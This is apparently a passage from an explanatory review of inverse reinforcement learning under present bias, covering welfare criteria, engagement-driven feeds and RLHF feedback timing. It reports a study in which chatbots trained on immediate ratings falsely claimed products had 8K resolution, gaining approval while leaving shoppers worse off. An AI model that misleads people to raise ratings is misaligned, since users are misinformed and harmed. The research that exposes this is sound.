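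To system 2, eating kale now is therefore worth 1 − ψ and eating the donut is worth −1, so the person chooses kale if ψ is below 2. If the snack comes tomorrow, both systems discount it, with γ₁ = 0.6 for system 1 and γ₂ = 0.99 for system 2. System 1 discounts more steeply, so resisting the donut takes less effort, and the person chooses kale if ψ is below 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 would eat a donut today but order kale for tomorrow. Two systems that each discount consistently can thus produce the preference reversal that other models attribute to hyperbolic discounting.

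Peysakhovich tested IRL on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie, using ψ = 5. Starting from a far corner, the simulated person walks around the donut to reach the smoothie, but starting near the donut, they eat it. Each learner received 50 noisy routes from every starting square, along with the true discount factors. Ordinary IRL inferred that the person likes donuts, because nothing else in a single-system model explains why they would eat one. An assistant using that reward would offer the person a donut, even though they would be better off with nothing by system 2's standards. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 likes donuts.

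This shows that the preferences can be recovered when the learner has the right equations, the right discount factors and plenty of data. It doesn't show that people make decisions this way. The calculation was also difficult even on a small grid, because methods that improve the fit step by step got stuck on poor answers. Peysakhovich had to use a slower search over the whole range of possibilities.

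### If the learner assumes the wrong bias

Peysakhovich also tested each of his two models on data from the type of person the other model describes. In the "sophisticated" model, system 1 foresees that system 2 will restrain it later, and in the "naive" model it doesn't. The sophisticated model ranked the preferences correctly when the data came from a naive person, but the naive model did no better than ordinary IRL when the data came from a sophisticated person. His labels describe what system 1 expects, so this result may not apply to naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters.

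For those, the gym example is a better guide. Suppose the learner is given the correct values of k = 1, −16 for exercise and 0 for going home, but uses the wrong model of how the person plans. The table adds an exponential learner with γ′ = 0.9 for comparison. The true reward is −1 for buying and 30 for the benefit. Both people would actually buy a membership 27% of the time if the exercise room were closed, and would accept a binding commitment to exercise 73% of the time.

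| Person | Learner's model | Inferred reward for buying | Inferred benefit | Predicted purchases, room closed | Predicted acceptance of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Naive | −3 | 30 | 5% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | Exponential | −1 | 16.7 | 27% | 13% |
| Naive | Sophisticated | 1 | 30 | 73% | 95% |
| Naive | Exponential | 1 | 16.7 | 73% | 52% |

A learner with the right discount function infers the benefit of exercise correctly even if it assumes the wrong type, because both types face the same choice at the gym door. Under the naive model, though, the sophisticated person should look forward to exercising, so the learner can explain their reluctance to buy a membership only by inferring that they dislike memberships. It would still correctly advise them to exercise, whereas the exponential learner would narrowly advise against it, but it would wrongly predict that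 they would turn down the commitment they need. Modelling the bias incorrectly is therefore better than ignoring it for some purposes and worse for others.

Assuming hyperbolic discounting can mislead a learner when the demonstrator has a different bias. Shah and colleagues return to the graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The learner might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Fitting a discount factor also doesn't always make up for what the learner's model leaves out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who doesn't notice everything on the road, then fits extra rewards, two kinds of noise and a discount rate to the driver's behaviour. In at least one simple scene, no combination of these captured the behaviour.

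### Pedestrians, drivers and a lunar lander

Nearly all the demonstrators in these comparisons are simulated, including every one with a known time inconsistency. Chan and colleagues explain that to score a learner on real people, researchers would need to know what those people truly want, which they would have to infer from behaviour or statements that the same biases may have distorted. Evans and colleagues relied on human judgements instead, and economists working with field data usually have no independent measure of preferences either.

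Researchers can avoid the problem by giving people a goal. Hong and colleagues asked ten people to play a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's location. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad. This supports modelling people's mistakes in general, but the mistake in this game was about physics.

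*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test on human data. It studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The learner trains several policies that share one reward function but differ in how many steps of reward they add up explicitly, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for drivers. It then estimates which mixture of these policies a person uses in each situation. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched what people did in episodes held back from training.

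| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies between situations | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions but had little effect on the inferred rewards. The rewards from the new model and standard IRL correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The rewards from two training runs of the new model correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the model of planning altered the reward only slightly more than retraining with a different random seed. Perhaps foresight doesn't matter much to the reward in these tasks, or perhaps both methods make the same errors. Kim and colleagues have no independent measure of what people wanted, so they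 can't tell which. They can't tell from predictive accuracy either, because direct copying predicted best without inferring any reward.

The drivers' horizons were also only 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, and someone who looks three seconds ahead on a highway may still save well for a pension. Participants in both tasks completed a separate test of delay discounting, which could help check whether driving horizon and discounting are related, but Kim and colleagues' two hypotheses concern anxiety and impulsivity. The inferred depth of more impulsive drivers changed more when a vehicle was ahead, but that measure of change was unstable, with a reproducibility of only 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs.

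Other work on human data fits a planning horizon without testing for bias. *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model* (2022) estimates a range of horizons for each driver to reproduce how that person drives. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) also has a horizon setting, and Kim and colleagues note that ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited number. The setting controls how much computing the program does, because after the tenth step the algorithm switches to a method that needs less computation to plan the rest of the way to the destination. The result therefore doesn't mean that travellers look only ten steps ahead.

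Assigning people a goal, as in the landing game, probably won't work as a test of present bias, because points, like money payments, offer little immediate temptation. Tedious work is a better test, but then the researchers don't know the reward, because they can't tell how unpleasant each person finds the work.

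## Which preferences should the learner serve when a person disagrees with themselves?

Even if a learner knew a person's rewards, discount function and way of planning exactly, it would still have to decide what to maximise, because a present-biased person ranks the same plans differently at different times.

### Four criteria, four recommendations

A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 could watch television, go for a walk, take a gym class or join a training course. The class and the course both require tedious paperwork at step 0. At step 1, someone who skipped the paperwork can still choose between television and the walk.

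| Option | Rewards | Undiscounted total | Long-run value (β set to 1) | Value at the start | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 5 at step 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Walk | 8 at step 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Gym class | −4 at step 0, 14 at step 2 | 10 | 7.3 | 1.7 | Too late |
| Training course | −4 at step 0, 20 at step 10 | 16 | 3.0 | −0.5 | Too late |

An assistant that ignored discounting would choose the training course. One that removed only the present bias would choose the class. One that enforced the person's initial plan would choose the walk, and one that followed what the person wanted at the moment would turn on the television.

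The initial plan differs from the long-run view here only because the paperwork is immediate. If every reward lay in the future, the two criteria would give the same result.

The gap between the undiscounted total and the long-run value depends on δ, which is unusually low in this example. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, calculate that an exponential discounter who cared 1% less about tomorrow than today would give a reward a year away a weight of only 0.026, which they consider absurd. If each step is a day, δ must therefore be very close to 1, and the two criteria will rarely favor different choices over the next few weeks. They can still favor different choices about pensions, where ignoring δ would override a person's steady impatience even though it involves no inconsistency.

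### The case for the long-run view

O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run criterion, which evaluates a plan as the person would have at some earlier time, with β = 1. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a criterion and advise analysts to state their assumptions and check whether other criteria would change the conclusion.

One argument for the long-run view is that the person holds it at most steps. In a trade-off between rewards at steps 5 and 6, for example, β affects the person's preference only at step 5, so they take the long-run view at every earlier step.

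O'Donoghue and Rabin also point out that the main alternative to the long-run view, the Pareto criterion, often gives the same answer. Under this criterion, a change is an improvement only if it goes against the person's preferences at no point in time. By both criteria, the naive gym member is worse off for wasting the fee, because they never gain from it. The criteria differ once the person is at the gym door. Exercising is better on the long-run view, but the Pareto criterion doesn't rank exercising against going home, because at that moment the person would rather go home.

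### The case for the present self

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, doubt the majority argument. Counting points in time favours the long-run view, but counting the situations people meet most often might favour the short-run one. A rare point of view can also be the best informed. Someone at the gym door may understand better than they did a week earlier how unpleasant exercise is. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle which view should count.

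They propose a criterion that never overrules a choice. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. For a quasi-hyperbolic person whose rewards are never negative, they prove that plan A passes this test against plan B exactly when

A's value with weights 1, βδ, (βδ)², … > B's value with weights 1, βδ, βδ², …

The first set of weights applies β again at every step, because present bias could affect every choice in some sequence of decisions. In the example, the walk fails the criterion because it scores 0.45² × 8 = 1.6 against 2.3 for television. Television also fails, scoring 2.3 against 3.2 for the walk, so the criterion recommends neither. The walk would pass if its reward were above 11.1, which is also the threshold above which the person would choose it at step 1.

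This caution makes the criterion nearly useless over long periods, as Bernheim and Rangel recognise. With β = 0.95 per day and δ = 1, a reward 30 days away must be 4.7 times as large as an immediate one to count as better, and a reward a year away must be more than 100 million times as large.

One option is to disregard some of the person's choices and count only those that settle a whole plan at once. For ordinary saving and spending problems, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment, which is close to their long-run view if the first period is short. An assistant would still need to know when the first moment was, because it would enforce a different plan if someone installed it on Tuesday instead of Monday.

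The learner could also disregard choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Stopping them respects what they want, because they don't know a car is coming. An assistant could correct errors in valuing delayed rewards for the same reason, but this wouldn't justify overriding a preference the person still has after the correction.

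In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden defends the present self more directly. He imagines planning on Friday to spend Saturday on chores, then waking to sunshine and going to the beach. A café owner who expected such impulses has bought extra crab, so he can have a crab sandwich. Sugden thinks she has served him well, although she ignored the plan he had when she ordered the crab. In his view, a person is the continuing series of selves who act, and the far-sighted planner has no special authority over them.

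Sugden also objects to calling impulsive choices biased. We can show that an optical illusion is an error by measuring the shapes, but we usually have no comparable way to measure how much a cinnamon bun is worth to somebody. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, extend this objection to economists who try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have without reasoning errors. These economists assume that sound reasoning would produce one complete and consistent ranking, but it may leave some pairs of options unranked. A choice between such options need not be a mistake just because it varies with the situation.

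*The econ within or the econ above* defends purified preferences by arguing that they don't require a perfectly rational agent hidden inside the person, if rationality means having consistent attitudes rather than reasoning in a particular way. That makes the idea less mysterious, but a learner still needs to know which attitudes to change when they conflict.

Sugden's view is hardest to accept for people who want to restrain themselves. A sophisticated gym member who would pay for a binding commitment does not regard every later wish as equally their own. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* presents the opposite attitude as an ideal, in which people treat their future preferences as theirs even if they would not now choose to have them. Some people may well have this attitude, but an assistant shouldn't assume that someone who has just asked it to block a website does.

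A learner that serves a person's choices may also fail to make them as happy as it could. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes someone who splits a prize fairly to avoid guilt but would be happier if somebody else imposed an unfair split in their favour. The person's choices can't reveal this, because they are responsible for any split they choose.

### When the bias is only a guess

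The dispute matters more in practice when the learner is unsure whether someone is biased at all. From the naive gym member's choices at the door, the learner can infer only that the immediate reward of exercising plus half its later benefit is −1. If the later benefit is 30, the immediate reward is −16, and exercising is worth 14 more than going home when both steps count equally; if the later benefit is 0, exercising is worth 1 less.

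Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the benefit is 30 and a 90% chance that it is 0. The expected gain from exercise is 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5, so an assistant that maximises expected long-run reward will push the person to exercise, even though it is 90% sure they would be worse off. More observations of the same behaviour would not change the 10% estimate. A benefit of −30 fits that behaviour equally well, and might describe someone who enjoys a sport that injures their back.

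Such calculations tend to favor the explanation that the person is present-biased, because that explanation implies large hidden benefits. O'Donoghue and Rabin give a reason to start with a low probability for it. They think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from taste, prices and early peer pressure than from differences in present bias.

Leaving people free to refuse does not remove the worry about paternalism. Sugden quotes a definition by Julian Le Grand and Bill New under which a government is paternalistic if it intends to correct a person's failure of judgement for that person's own good. If we apply a similar definition to assistants, one that only rearranged the options to correct a person's bias would be paternalistic too. If its estimate of the bias were wrong, there would be no failure to correct.

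### How a well-meaning platform can go wrong

Social media companies face this problem on a large scale because they infer what users want mostly from what users do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

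Their model deliberately leaves out the profit motive, so the platform wants only to make users happy. Like Peysakhovich's learner, it divides each user into an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, and it counts only system 2's preferences as the user's own. A visit works as follows:

1. Each item is worth v to system 2 on average, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.
2. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
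3. Each item also has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item whether or not system 2 wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".
4. System 2 foresees all this, and visits only if it expects to gain overall.

The average number of items viewed and the average net benefit are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

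The first term in each covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when the user would like to leave but can't stop. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 28 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

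A platform that measured only the length of visits could not distinguish the second row from the third. If it kept increasing moreishness, visits would lengthen until p reached about 0.91, and then the user would quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because it may also be more valuable. If v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, users benefit most when p is about 0.55. Visits keep getting longer until p is about 0.94, where the net benefit is zero.

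Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold users' interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case can occur even when users are consistent, for example when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. Engagement is a nearly ideal guide to what is best for users if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value.

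The model contains no data on how moreish real feeds are. Its conclusion also depends on giving no weight to system 1's enjoyment, an assumption Sugden rejects.

### Feeds ranked by what people say

Experiments find a gap between what feeds promote and what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by stated preferences instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

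In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their rankings matched those of a feed designed to maximise engagement less closely than random orderings did, so participants were not simply indifferent to what the engagement ranking promoted. Their feeds contained about as many posts from across the political divide as the engagement feed, which is some evidence against the worry about agreeable content.

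However, asking people what they want does not guarantee a feed they like better. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred the interview-based feed to a baseline 40% of the time and the baseline 38% of the time. They also reacted more strongly, both for and against, to the interview-based feeds than to feeds specified through a structured form. Perhaps interviews capture some people's wishes well and others' badly.

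None of these results isolates present bias. People may click on a hostile post because they want to know what the other side is saying, and may tell a researcher they dislike it because that answer sounds better. To show time inconsistency, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same posts before they scroll and again while they are scrolling.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

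Developers of AI assistants face a related problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that evaluators rate highly. Evaluators usually rate an answer right after reading it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these immediate ratings reward a model for making people optimistic, whether or not things turn out well.

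One experiment tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot could see each product's features. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

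Liang and colleagues trained some models on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained others with a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), in which a language model simulates what would happen after the shopper's decision and the evaluator gives a rating after seeing that outcome. The simulation can help even if it isn't perfectly accurate. As long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

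Another language model served as the evaluator during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought the product had learned whether it met their needs.

| Average result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
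| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so immediate feedback did not show that one chatbot was much worse. Shoppers who used it did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

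This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the shoppers' problem was false information, not present bias. Liang and colleagues define a person's utility with ordinary exponential discounting, so their theory does not cover people whose preferences shift. The models were also small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and the outcome was a single fact that the simulation could reveal at once. Liang and colleagues note that advice with complicated long-term consequences would need a more adaptive simulation.

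For a present-biased person, hindsight could introduce the opposite error. The effort of exercise is over by the time the benefit arrives, so someone who gave past effort no weight would approve of exercise that took 40 units of effort and gave 30 units of benefit. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices can't reveal how people weight the past, because nobody can choose past consumption.

### What each remedy needs

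| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in advance | Enough delay that none of the consequences is immediate | People may not foresee their circumstances |
| Offering a commitment | A person who expects to give in | Naive people see no reason to accept |
| Asking afterwards | Real or simulated consequences | People may give past costs too little weight |

Asking in advance suits recurring choices, such as what to eat or how long to scroll. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Optimal taxes for sin goods* studies a "sin licence" that makes people decide beforehand how much of an unhealthy product they will consume, and finds that such schemes can sometimes work better than a simple tax. An assistant could similarly ask on Sunday how much television someone wants to watch that week. It would still need a rule for what to do if they changed their mind by Wednesday, which might be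 because of temptation or because they were ill.

Offering commitments is the least paternalistic remedy because it leaves the decision with the person. But an assistant should be careful about what it infers when someone accepts one. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people who buy snacks in small packets, which looks like a way to limit their own eating, but the buyers may instead keep underestimating how many they will want.

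Later judgements are hard to collect, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys produce far less data than clicks. They suggest using surveys to check when engagement is a good guide, instead of ranking everything by survey answers. For example, if satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the third row of the table above, users would say they had wanted 5 items but view 14, and the 9 extra items imply that p is 0.9.

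A platform that suspects its content is moreish could also try a mild measure such as inserting breaks. In the model, a break has no value and doesn't tempt the user to continue, but it also doesn't satisfy system 2's interest. If one item in ten in that row were a break, the average visit would shorten from 14 items to about 10, and the net benefit would rise from 1 to about 5. Adding the same breaks to the original, non-moreish content would lower the benefit only from 10 to about 9.4. Breaks are therefore a fairly safe choice for a platform that doesn't know which kind of content it has.
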